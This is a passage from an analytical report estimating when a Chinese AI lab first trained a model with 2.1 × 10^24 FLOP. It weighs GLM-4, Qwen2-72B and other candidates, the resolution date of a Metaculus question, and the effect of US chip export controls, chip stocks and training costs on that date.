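This is 5% short of the threshold, and the model would have crossed with another 150 billion tokens. The formula leaves out attention, which would add 2 or 3% for passages of about 4,000 tokens, and several times as much for any part of the training that used much longer ones. A modest amount of long-text training could therefore have put the model over the threshold. Qwen1.5-110B may have crossed in April 2024, but nobody outside Alibaba can show that it did, even with a more exact formula, because the token count is itself inferred from the rest of the series.

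DeepSeek-V2 came out in early May 2024 and caused more excitement than the other three models, mainly because it was cheap to use. It was also the smallest training run of the four, using little more than half the threshold compute even with attention included. It appears to cross the threshold only if its compute is estimated from its total parameters or its test scores.

### The case for GLM-4

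Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4 (0116) took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. "0116" is the release date, 16 January, and distinguishes this version from later ones. Epoch AI labels the estimate "High-precision" and says it is based on the parameter count and the size of the dataset. If both inputs are right, the run used more than five times the threshold, but neither is well established for the January model.

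The token count probably comes from Zhipu. Zeng and colleagues state that the GLM-4 models have "to date" been pre-trained on ten trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English. Dividing Epoch AI's total by six times ten trillion gives exactly 200 billion parameters, so Epoch AI presumably used that size, but its source is unclear. Zhipu kept the weights private, and Tang said in 2024 that GLM-4 was available only through Zhipu's paid interface, so outsiders can't count the parameters as they can for Qwen2-72B. Epoch AI labels this estimate "High-precision", as it does the one for Llama 3.1-405B, for which Meta published both the size and the token count, so the label seems to describe the method of calculation more than the quality of the inputs.

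Ten trillion tokens may also be too many for the January version. Zeng and colleagues, writing in the summer of 2024, half a year after its release, said that Zhipu made it by taking the "first cutoff checkpoint" of GLM-4 (a saved copy of the unfinished model) and preparing that copy for users. The May and June versions had "an upgrade on both pre-training and alignment", so at least some of the ten trillion tokens probably came later. A slide from Tang's talk in Chinese that same summer mentions only "several trillion" tokens of Chinese and English text, but the slide may have been old.

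The figure of ten trillion tokens is credible for mid-2024. Zhipu also gives it for GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights, which it claims outperformed Meta's Llama-3-8B with less training compute. Training nine billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI's figure for Llama-3-8B is 7.2 × 10^23, so the token count is consistent with Zhipu's claim about compute. This supports the size of Zhipu's dataset in June, but doesn't show how much of it the company had used by January.

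The timing is another reason to doubt that GLM-4 used the full 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Zeng and colleagues don't date the start of its training, but they describe it after ChatGLM3, which Zhipu released on 27 October 2023. Training may well have started before that release. If it started afterwards, Zhipu had at most 81 days for training and post-training before GLM-4 went on sale. Performing 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 81 days at 40% utilisation would take almost 14,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's A100, more than half the number reportedly used to train GPT-4. Reaching the threshold would take about 2,400.

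So the estimate could easily be too high by a factor of two or three, but it would have to be too high by a factor of 5.7 for GLM-4 to have missed the threshold. With 200 billion parameters, GLM-4 needed only 1.75 trillion training tokens to reach it. If it was the same size as GLM-130B, it needed 2.7 trillion. Before GLM-4, Zhipu had also trained models of 66 billion parameters and less to study how performance grows with scale. A 66-billion-parameter GLM-4 would have needed 5.3 trillion tokens. About the only realistic way for the January model to have fallen short is if it was half the size of the company's 2022 model and was trained on about half the text that Zhipu reported six months later.

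A mixture-of-experts design could also have kept GLM-4 below 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, since 200 billion total parameters might then mean only 20 billion active ones. But Zeng and colleagues list the model's main design choices, down to the width of its layers and the few places where it keeps bias terms, and they mention no experts or routing, so GLM-4 was probably a dense model.

GLM-4's test scores are consistent with training compute above the threshold, but they can't confirm Epoch AI's estimate. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Zeng and colleagues report 44.8% for GLM-130B, 71.0% for GLM-3 and 83.3% for the May version of GLM-4, which they describe as slightly better than the January version. Alibaba reported 84.2% for Qwen2-72B, which was trained with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-4. A model could therefore match GLM-4's score with training compute not far above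 the threshold. It might need even less, since Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were too high for all three Chinese models on which it tried this method.

Taken together, GLM-4 very likely crossed. The exact figure of 1.2 × 10^25 deserves much less confidence.

### ERNIE 4.0 and the other closed models

Baidu presented ERNIE 4.0 on 17 October 2023, three months before GLM-4, and claimed that it was as good as GPT-4. Baidu gave no parameter count, token count or training time. According to press reports, it had a cluster of ten thousand chips. If these were as fast as A100s and ran at 40% utilisation, they would have reached 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Baidu therefore probably had enough computing power, but much of the cluster may have been busy with other work. Baidu could also have built ERNIE 4.0 partly by continuing to train an earlier ERNIE model. This evidence supports at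 most about a 50% chance that training ERNIE 4.0 took 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Five more companies introduced large closed models between March and May 2024. For most of them, the formula at least gives what reaching the threshold would have required. StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, previewed Step-2 in March with about a trillion parameters, and MiniMax released abab 6.5 in April with a similar number. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and neither company disclosed the active parameters. In DeepSeek's two models of 2024, 5.5% and 9% of the parameters were active. At those shares, a trillion-parameter model would need 6.4 trillion or 3.9 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. A well-funded lab could have used either amount in early 2024, but there's no evidence that StepFun or MiniMax did.

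SenseTime said that it trained SenseNova 5.0, released in late April, on more than ten trillion tokens. With ten trillion tokens, a model needs 35 billion active parameters to reach 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be modest for a flagship. 01.AI released Yi-Large in mid-May, with a parameter count in the hundreds of billions or somewhat below, depending on how its announcement is translated. At 100 billion active parameters, Yi-Large would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens, only slightly more than 01.AI had reported for its much smaller Yi-34B the year before. Both models probably crossed the threshold, but they affect the date only if GLM-4 did not cross it.

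ByteDance's Doubao-pro is the largest of the group, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's list. As with GLM-4, Epoch AI calls the estimate "High-precision" and bases it on a parameter count and dataset size that ByteDance did not document in a technical report. ByteDance launched the Doubao family in mid-May 2024 and kept updating it under the same name, so the estimate may be for a version from later that year. Even the first version came four months after GLM-4. A judge who rejects GLM-4 because its inputs can't be traced would have to reject Doubao-pro too.

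ERNIE 4.0, Step-2, abab 6.5, SenseNova 5.0 and Yi-Large are not among the 33 models that Epoch AI puts at 10^25 FLOP or more. Their absence is almost no evidence about whether they reached 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of that level. Epoch AI looked for Chinese candidates on two Chinese leaderboards and examined those that scored above models known to have used just under 10^25 FLOP. It also found 22 models worldwide that it could neither include nor rule out. A Chinese model trained with 3 or 5 × 10^24 FLOP, with undisclosed details, would not be expected to appear in either group.

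### The first run that anyone can check

Checking a model's training compute requires a published parameter count and token count. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues surveyed models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Of the 81 models with known training compute, 19 came from China. Twelve of those 19 had weights that anyone could download, so their parameter counts can be verified.

Of the 38 downloadable models from all countries, 86% took less than 10^24 FLOP to train. About five took more, including Qwen-72B, at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest, Falcon-180B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, at 3.8 × 10^24. Any Chinese model that can be checked and that crossed 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP before April 2024 would have to be one of the few others, and none of the known Chinese models was large enough. The Chinese models to check from the following two months are Qwen1.5-110B,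 which has no token count of its own, and DeepSeek-V2, which is clearly too small.

Qwen2-72B is the first Chinese model whose crossing can be checked from published figures. Alibaba released it on 7 June 2024, and those figures put its training compute about 45% above the threshold, enough to clear it under every reasonable way of counting. The calculation relies on Alibaba's own report of seven trillion training tokens. Outsiders can't verify every input for any Chinese model that crossed in this period.

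The survey would have missed some models. Rahman and colleagues searched Baidu for Chinese terms such as "trillion parameter" and "large AI model", read the first 100 results for each and went through two Chinese leaderboards. They warned that labs may build large models without announcing them. Epoch AI's later count includes about 65 Chinese models up to early April 2024, more than three times as many as the survey. The American total rose by a similar factor, from 43 to about 131. Some of the increase must come from models the survey missed, and some probably comes from Epoch AI's decision to include models whose compute is less certain. These omissions matter little for a crossing that can be checked, since a model with open weights, a published token count and record size for China would have been hard to overlook.

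### The date that Metaculus recorded

Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) resolved to 28 May 2024. No explanation from the resolver has been found, and it is unknown which model decided the question.

None of the models in the table appeared on 28 May. Yi-Large and Doubao had come out about two weeks earlier, and Qwen2-72B followed ten days later. The round hour suggests that somebody entered the date by hand. On the same day, Metaculus resolved dschwarz and will_aldred's question on whether there would be a frontier lab in China. One event could have decided both questions if the definition of a frontier lab used the same threshold. But since no release matches the date, it seems more likely that someone went through a list of open questions that day and settled the overdue ones.

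Another question from the same group supports this. It asked about a frontier lab in a non-democracy and resolved on 6 September 2023, the day the Abu Dhabi institute released Falcon-180B. Falcon was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the threshold, which is very probably why that question resolved Yes while the Chinese one stayed open. This also suggests that both questions were decided on compute, and that the resolver in 2023 either acted on the day of the release or entered the release date afterwards. There was no matching release in May 2024.

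The resolver could have had several models in mind. By the end of May, GLM-4 had been available for four months, though Zhipu had not yet reported that it was trained on ten trillion tokens. Qwen1.5-110B used 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which might generously be counted as "about 10% of GPT-4". Yi-Large had just done well in public comparisons. DeepSeek-V2 was three weeks old and widely discussed, and it would appear to have used about five times the threshold if its total parameters were put in the formula. If the resolver relied on that calculation, the answer was still correct even though the method was wrong.

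At least one person at Metaculus had counted a Chinese model as frontier much earlier. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) opened on 11 January 2024 and resolved Yes on 15 February. Zhipu released GLM-4 on 16 January. If GLM-4 was the reason, and if "frontier" was defined by training compute here too, Metaculus had grounds to resolve the FLOP question in February as well. But the wording of this question is about a model rather than a lab, and its criteria may have rested on test scores.

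Recording the date a question was settled instead of the date of the event doesn't affect the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it gives the wrong answer to a "when" question and makes forecasts that were too late look more accurate than they were. If GLM-4 was the first Chinese model to cross the threshold, the recorded answer is 133 days late.

Even counting only documented runs, a Chinese lab had almost certainly crossed the threshold by 28 May. Qwen2-72B passed it about two-thirds of the way through its training text. If that had happened after 28 May, Alibaba would have had less than ten days to process the last 2.2 trillion tokens, carry out all the post-training, and test and release the models.

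### A date for each standard of proof

GLM-4, from January 2024, is the earliest Chinese model that is clearly more likely than not to have crossed the threshold. ERNIE 4.0 would move the date back to October 2023, but the case for it rests on what Baidu could have done with its chips. That evidence is too weak to choose it over GLM-4, which has an actual estimate of its training compute.

GLM-4 also comes first for anyone who accepts estimates by a research organisation, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative does in its own question. Zhipu disclosed the token count used in the estimate, but for a later date than the one that matters, and the parameter count can't be traced to a source. If the developer must have disclosed both inputs, GLM-4 doesn't qualify and the date moves to June.

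If the calculation must be one that anyone can repeat, the first Chinese model to cross the threshold was Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June 2024. Its training passed 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP some weeks or months before that, but Alibaba has not said when.

These are release dates, so each is somewhat later than the training that the question is about. Pretraining of the first GLM-4 version must have ended early enough before 16 January to leave time for several stages of post-training. If that version crossed the threshold at all, it probably did so by the end of 2023. A resolver who dated the crossing by the training run could therefore defend an answer in 2023 without relying on ERNIE 4.0, but could not defend a particular day or month.

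### What undisclosed runs could change

New information about secret or poorly documented training runs can only move the first crossing earlier. If Baidu published the size and token count of ERNIE 4.0, the best date might become October 2023 under all three standards. If GLM-4 turned out to be a small model, one of the spring releases would probably take its place, and the date would still be earlier than Metaculus's.

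The most important gap is the second half of 2023. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were training large models by then, and ByteDance had not yet released its flagship to outside customers. Any of them could have completed a run of 2 or 3 × 10^24 FLOP and used the model only in its own products, or abandoned it because it was disappointing. A survey based on announcements and leaderboards would miss a failed run of this size. It is debatable whether such a run should count, since the question is when a lab will "train a model", and a lab that gives up after 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP has arguably trained one.

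An undisclosed crossing is much less plausible before mid-2023. The largest documented Chinese training runs were still well below the threshold then, and labs had good reason to publicize a larger one. Baidu, Huawei and BAAI had all advertised their models by parameter count, and training with several times GPT-3's compute would have been a stronger claim. Most of the plausible dates for the true first crossing fall between the summer of 2023 and January 2024, and GLM-4 is the latest model likely to have been the first.

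## The chips the run needed and the chips Chinese labs had

A training run of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 3,200 of Nvidia's A100 chips for two months, or about 1,000 of its newer H100s. By the end of 2023, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba each appear to have bought many times more chips than that, even though the United States had been restricting sales to China for over a year. The restrictions probably made the first Chinese run of this size harder and more expensive, but probably didn't determine when it happened.

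### From FLOP to chips

The easiest way to compare the threshold with a stock of chips is to convert it into chip-days. A chip-day is one chip running for one day, or 86,400 seconds. At its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, an A100 would do this much in a day:

(312 × 10^12) × 86,400 ≈ 2.70 × 10^19 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's typical range, this falls to 1.08 × 10^19 FLOP. The threshold therefore takes:

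(2.1 × 10^24) ÷ (1.08 × 10^19) ≈ 195,000 chip-days

The same steps give the figures for the other chips Chinese labs could have used. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links to other chips. Nvidia later designed the H20, a much slower chip, for China. The Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend 910B. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the peak speeds of the A100, the H100 and the 910B.

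| Chip | Peak speed at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | Assumed utilisation | Chip-days | Chips for 30 days | Chips for 60 days | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 or A800 | 312 × 10^12 | 40% | 195,000 | 6,500 | 3,200 | 2,200 |
| H100 or H800 | 989 × 10^12 | 40% | 61,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| H20 | About 148 × 10^12 | 40% | 411,000 | 13,700 | 6,800 | 4,600 |
| Ascend 910B | 376 × 10^12 | 30% | 215,000 | 7,200 | 3,600 | 2,400 |

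According to the table, DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s should need 30 days to reach the threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At the pace DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3, the cluster passed the threshold after about 31 days if attention counts towards the total, and after about 35 days if it doesn't.

Utilisation is the least certain input. The A100 figure rises to 260,000 chip-days at 30% utilisation and falls to 156,000 at 50%. The table assumes a lower value, 30%, for the Ascend 910B because Blablová and Rahman describe utilisation in large clusters of Huawei chips as historically poor. They give no number, so the 30% is a guess. At 20% utilisation, a two-month run would take about 5,400 Ascend chips instead of 3,600.

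A lab can use fewer chips if it trains for longer, but only within limits. In principle, a single H100 could finish the run in 168 years and 61,000 of them could finish it in a day, but no lab would do either. Very large clusters lose time to communication between chips and to hardware failures, while a run that lasts much longer than three months risks producing a model that is already out of date.

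### What the United States stopped China from buying

Nvidia sold the A100 freely in China until the summer of 2022. On 26 August the US government told the company it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 there, according to a filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*.

Six weeks later the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that performs 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers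 scores exactly 4,800. The bureau said it would refuse most applications.

The A100 only just met both conditions. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4% above the limit, and its links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. The H100 was far above the limits, with a score of about 15,800 and links of 900 GB/s.

Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing only the links. It did this with the A800, which keeps the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanges data at 400 GB/s, as The Express Tribune reported. The rule also covered chips that buyers could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, so Nvidia stressed that nobody could do this with the A800. Nvidia said A800 production began in the third quarter of 2022, so the chip replaced the A100 with hardly any gap. Nvidia later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way.

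Slower links lower utilisation because a large model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. But the loss can be small if engineers arrange the work well. DeepSeek's engineers measured about 39% utilisation on H800s, close to the middle of the normal range. The bureau came to believe that the replacement chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

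In October 2023 the US government closed this gap by dropping the condition about links, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Any chip with a score of at least 4,800 now needed a licence. A second limit covered data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a high performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. CSET gives the density cut-off as 5.92 per square millimetre.

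Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the chips the rule affected. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October that it applied immediately (Fox Business, *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*).

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a score of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a lighter licensing procedure began for chips of moderate density. It could be sold without a licence as long as its density also stayed under 3.2. This time Nvidia had to cut the chip's arithmetic speed, to less than half that of an A800 and about 15% that of an H800. The H20 is more useful for running finished models than for training them, because running a model depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory.

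### How many chips reached China

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of each chip Chinese customers bought legally. The table's last column compares each stock with the number of chips needed for a two-month training run of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China | Estimated number bought | Share needed for a two-month run |
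|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to autumn 2022 | 198,000 | 1.6% |
| A800 | Autumn 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 2.7% |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 116,000 | 0.9% |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.5% |

If every A100 in China had worked on the same run in the autumn of 2022, they would have reached 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in about a day. Adding the A800s and H800s that followed over the next year would have cut that to about seven hours. China as a whole therefore had far more than enough chips for a run of this size more than a year before Zhipu released GLM-4.

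ChinaTalk considers the A100 figure less certain than those for later Nvidia chips, because Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide and China's share is hard to separate. But even if the true number was only a quarter of the estimate, a two-month run would have needed less than 7% of the stock. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) gives some independent support for the order of magnitude. Citing the Chinese publication Jitwei, it reports that the whole Chinese market ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips in 2022, which would be 100,000 chips at roughly $10,000 each.

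Smuggling adds to the totals but probably came too late to affect the first crossing. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese buyers had little reason to smuggle large numbers of chips before the end of 2023 because they could still buy the A800 and H800 legally. For 2024, it cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with a median of 140,000 smuggled chips and a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites over 100,000 for the same year, but this very probably comes from the same study, so it isn't independent confirmation. Even the low end of the range would be enough for several runs at the threshold if one lab could obtain all the chips, but they would have arrived after GLM-4 was finished.

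National totals also show how far China was behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that China had about 15% of the computing power of the large AI clusters it identified by March 2025, compared with 75% for the United States. Its data cover an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total. Epoch AI, which counts chip purchases instead, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. China's small share doesn't mean that a run at the threshold was difficult, because by 2024 a run could exceed 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and still be small by world standards.

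### What one lab could use for one run

The training run needed several thousand chips of the same kind at the same time for weeks, preferably in one building and connected by a fast network. No lab could use all of China's chips, because they belonged to many companies, which also used them to rank videos, choose advertisements and serve chatbots, and rented them to cloud customers. Chips bought during a year also arrive in batches, so a company that bought 30,000 in 2023 had only some of them for most of that year.

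The best figures for individual companies are the research firm Omdia's estimates of chip purchases. By Omdia's estimates, as summarised in Longport's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?*, Tencent bought 50,000 H800s in 2023, Baidu 30,000 and Alibaba 25,000. A two-month run at the threshold would have needed 2% of Tencent's H800s, 3.4% of Baidu's or 4.1% of Alibaba's.

By these estimates, the three companies together would have bought 105,000 of the 116,000 H800s that ChinaTalk estimates for the whole country. That leaves about 11,000 for ByteDance, the start-ups and every other buyer, which seems too few. Either Omdia's figures are too high, perhaps because they include some A800s, or ChinaTalk's is too low.

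It is also unclear how many chips ByteDance ordered. Tom's Hardware reported that the company alone had ordered about 100,000 A100s and H800s in 2023, worth about $1 billion. Malay Mail (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba together had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion. These may be the same order, with one report naming the wrong buyer. If the four companies split the A800s equally, each would have received about 25,000, almost eight times as many as a two-month run needs.

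Apart from Baidu's reported cluster of ten thousand chips, very little is public about how many of these chips any company connected into one cluster. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s are well documented but were not used for DeepSeek-V3 until 2024. If we cautiously assume that each of the other companies could spare a tenth of the H800s it had bought by Omdia's figures, Alibaba could have reached the threshold in about 25 days, Baidu in about 20 and Tencent in about 12. If Omdia's figures are twice the true numbers, these times double, but all three companies could still have finished in under two months.

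Start-ups are harder to assess because nobody seems to have published estimates of their chip purchases. Zhipu matters most, since GLM-4 is the best candidate for the first Chinese model to reach the threshold. If Zhipu trained GLM-4 in the 81 days between the releases of ChatGLM3 and GLM-4, it would have needed about 760 H800s to reach the threshold and about 4,300 to reach Epoch AI's full estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It could plausibly have bought or rented 760, but 4,300 would have been a considerable share of the chips left after the biggest companies had made their purchases.

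Chinese labs could also rent access to chips from foreign cloud providers, including American ones. CSET notes that the October 2023 rule still allowed this, though it required licences for the same chips when they were sold to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. There is little sign that Chinese labs trained large models this way so early. A Metaculus question on whether a Chinese company would train a frontier model on American cloud computing before 2025, *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), resolved No. This is weak evidence, because neither the lab nor the cloud provider would have had much reason to announce such a run, and the question doesn't cover providers from other countries.

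The largest companies added to their chip stocks again in 2024, although mostly with slower chips. Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips than anybody*. Hopper chips include the H20 as well as the faster H100 and H800. If all 230,000 of one company's chips were H20s, they would have had about as much arithmetic speed as 34,000 H800s, still enough for over thirty simultaneous two-month runs at the threshold.

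### Chips made in China

Judging by its specifications, Huawei's Ascend 910B was good enough for a run of this size. Blablová and Rahman put its peak speed at 376 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a fifth more than the A100's, and its memory is slightly faster. Yet of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, developers trained over 90% on Western hardware. Some of these models were joint projects with American, British or Australian institutions, whose researchers could use foreign chips more easily, but developers also trained a clear majority of the rest on Nvidia chips.

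Blablová and Rahman name Spark 3.5, which the speech-technology company iFLYTEK released in January 2024, as the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Huawei had reportedly trained PanGu-Σ on its own Ascend chips the year before, so the claim can't be true in the broadest sense. It may mean that iFLYTEK's whole system was Chinese, or it may leave out Huawei's own research models. Spark 3.5 is still the first widely reported example, and it came out in the same month as GLM-4. It isn't known whether Spark 3.5 reached the threshold.

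The timing of Huawei's chip production was a bigger obstacle than the amount. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, enough for 55 two-month runs at the threshold, while Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips. But according to ChinaTalk, Huawei only began producing the 910B in the first quarter of 2024. That date can't be exactly right if iFLYTEK trained Spark 3.5 on the chip, and Blablová and Rahman date its release to 2022, but ChinaTalk's report does suggest that few labs could have bought thousands of 910Bs in 2023.

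Production was low partly because of yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, reportedly had a yield below 50% on the relevant process, compared with 90% at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Low yield makes working chips scarcer and more expensive, but not slower. Huawei also seems to have had another source. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that, after the controls came into force, TSMC made over two million of the 910B's main processor dies for companies secretly acting on Huawei's behalf.

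It's harder to judge how well Huawei's chips work together. Blablová and Rahman list the 910B's link speed as 392 GB/s, almost the same as the A800's 400 GB/s. Chinese labs trained large models on A800s, so link speed alone shouldn't have ruled out a run at the threshold. But Blablová and Rahman also write that Huawei used the later Ascend 910C with a common type of connection that carries only 64 GB/s, until it developed a faster one of its own. The speed a lab gets therefore depends on the server and the network as well as the chip.

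Software was probably a larger obstacle than speed. Nearly all AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for controlling its chips, which came out twelve years before Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers complain that CANN crashes often and has poor documentation. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK to help move training programs from CUDA to CANN. Each crash in a large run wastes time on thousands of chips, so a lab with enough Nvidia chips had good reason to train on those and use Huawei's to run finished models. ByteDance and Tencent have said they planned to do this.

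A run of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP was still possible on Chinese chips. By mid-2025 Huawei had disclosed training runs on several thousand Ascend chips. That is far fewer than the largest American clusters have, but a run at the threshold needs only 2,400 to 7,200. If Nvidia had stopped selling to China completely in 2022, a Chinese lab would probably still have reached the threshold on Huawei's chips, perhaps a year or so later, once Huawei was producing enough of them and the software had improved.

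### Did the export controls delay the crossing?

The main argument for a delay is that Chinese companies never received many of the chips they ordered. In August 2023, Malay Mail reported that the four largest buyers had ordered $4 billion worth of chips for delivery in 2024, four times as much as for 2023. The October rule put most of these orders at risk. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia was trying to deliver some of them early when the rule came into force. TrendForce (2023), a market research company, then expected the four companies' combined share of shipments to fall from about 6.3% in 2023 to less than 4% in 2024. The controls also hurt China's own chip designers. The BR100 from the Chinese company Biren was slightly faster than the H100 by its specifications, but Biren never produced it in large numbers because the controls kept the company from using TSMC.

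The missing chips would have arrived too late to bring the first crossing forward, though they would certainly have let Chinese labs train more in 2024. GLM-4 went on sale only 85 days after the ban on the A800 and H800 took effect, so Zhipu must have had most of the chips it used before the ban. Qwen2-72B came later, but training it took only about 89,000 chip-days on H800s. A tenth of the H800s that Omdia says Alibaba bought in 2023 could have done that training in 36 days.

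The earlier rule, from October 2022, is more likely to have caused a delay, but probably only a small one. It took effect 15 months before GLM-4 came out, and from then on Chinese labs could only buy Nvidia chips with slower links. DeepSeek needed about 31 days to reach the threshold at 39% utilisation. If faster links had raised utilisation to 50%, the top of the normal range, it would have needed about 24 days. DeepSeek had worked hard to reduce the time its chips spent waiting, so a less skilled lab might have lost more. But even if the slower links had halved utilisation, a two-month run would have taken four months on the same chips, or two months on twice as many. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba all had enough chips to double the cluster.

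The size of Chinese labs' training runs before the controls is also evidence against a long delay. At 40% utilisation, about 480 A100s could have trained GLM-130B in two months. When Tsinghua and Zhipu finished that model in July 2022, China probably had well over a hundred thousand A100s. Chinese labs were therefore training far smaller models than their chips would have allowed. Their largest documented runs then grew about fourfold under the first rule, up to Alibaba's release of Qwen-72B in November 2023. The runs might have grown faster without the rule, but a shortage of chips doesn't seem to have held the labs back in 2022.

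Others could argue that the controls came too late to matter for a run of this size. According to Fortune, Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 when Washington banned the A800 and H800, and CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on their stockpiles. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had allowed no long transition period in 2022 because six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. In practice, however, buyers had a year to stockpile A800s and H800s.

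This is right about the 2023 rule, but the 2022 rule wasn't too late, since it came into force before any Chinese lab is known to have come close to the threshold. If it had also covered chips with slower links, labs would have had to rely on the A100s they already owned. The largest companies would still have had enough, but start-ups would have had to rent A100s. The main problem with the 2022 rule was therefore that it allowed chips with slower links, and a stricter version might well have delayed a company like Zhipu.

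The controls probably raised labs' costs but didn't determine when they first trained a model of this size. Labs had to order chips early in case the rules changed, adapt their software to slower links and, in some cases, move programs to Huawei's chips. A company with tens of thousands of chips could manage these problems. Even if the controls had doubled the number of chip-days needed to reach 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, Alibaba would have needed about 2,000 H800s for a two-month run instead of 1,000, and 2,000 was 8% of the number it had reportedly bought.

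Higher costs can delay a small lab's training run. A start-up with 2,000 A800s would need 97 days to reach the threshold at 40% utilisation. If the chips' slower links halved utilisation, the run would take 195 days, and the lab might decide not to start it. The controls could therefore have delayed the first crossing by a few months if Zhipu was the first to cross and had few chips to spare. Evidence that Zhipu or another start-up planned such a run in early 2023 but couldn't find the hardware would make such a delay much more plausible.

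The controls mattered more for larger runs. Training at GPT-4 scale takes about 10,000 H800s or 32,000 A100s for two months. The H800s alone would have been about two-fifths of the number Alibaba reportedly bought in 2023, and more than most start-ups could rent. At that scale, losing the 2024 orders could easily have determined when a lab could start.

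## What else set the date

Large Chinese companies had enough chips to train a model with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP by late 2022, but GLM-4, the first Chinese model that likely used that much compute, came out more than a year later. The best explanation is that most Chinese labs committed to large language models only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They then needed time to raise money, collect text and build teams. Any of these could have been the constraint that delayed the first such model.

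### What the run cost

At 40% utilisation the run takes about 61,000 H800 chip-days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to:

61,000 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.9 million

Both the rent and the utilisation are uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that H800s rent for $1.50 to $3.00 per hour and run at 15 to 35% utilisation. With those ranges, a run of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP would cost between about $2.5 million and $12 million. If Epoch AI's estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4 is right, that model would have cost about $17 million at $2 per hour and 40% utilisation.

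Chinese observers at the time expected costs of about this size. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), a profile of the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, put one training run at about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) and getting started at 50 million yuan. At $2 per chip-hour, 10 million yuan buys about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold. The article also mentions $300 million as the price of entering the field, which presumably covers a cluster, staff and years of research. High-Flyer had invested 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) in a cluster with about 10,000 A100s.

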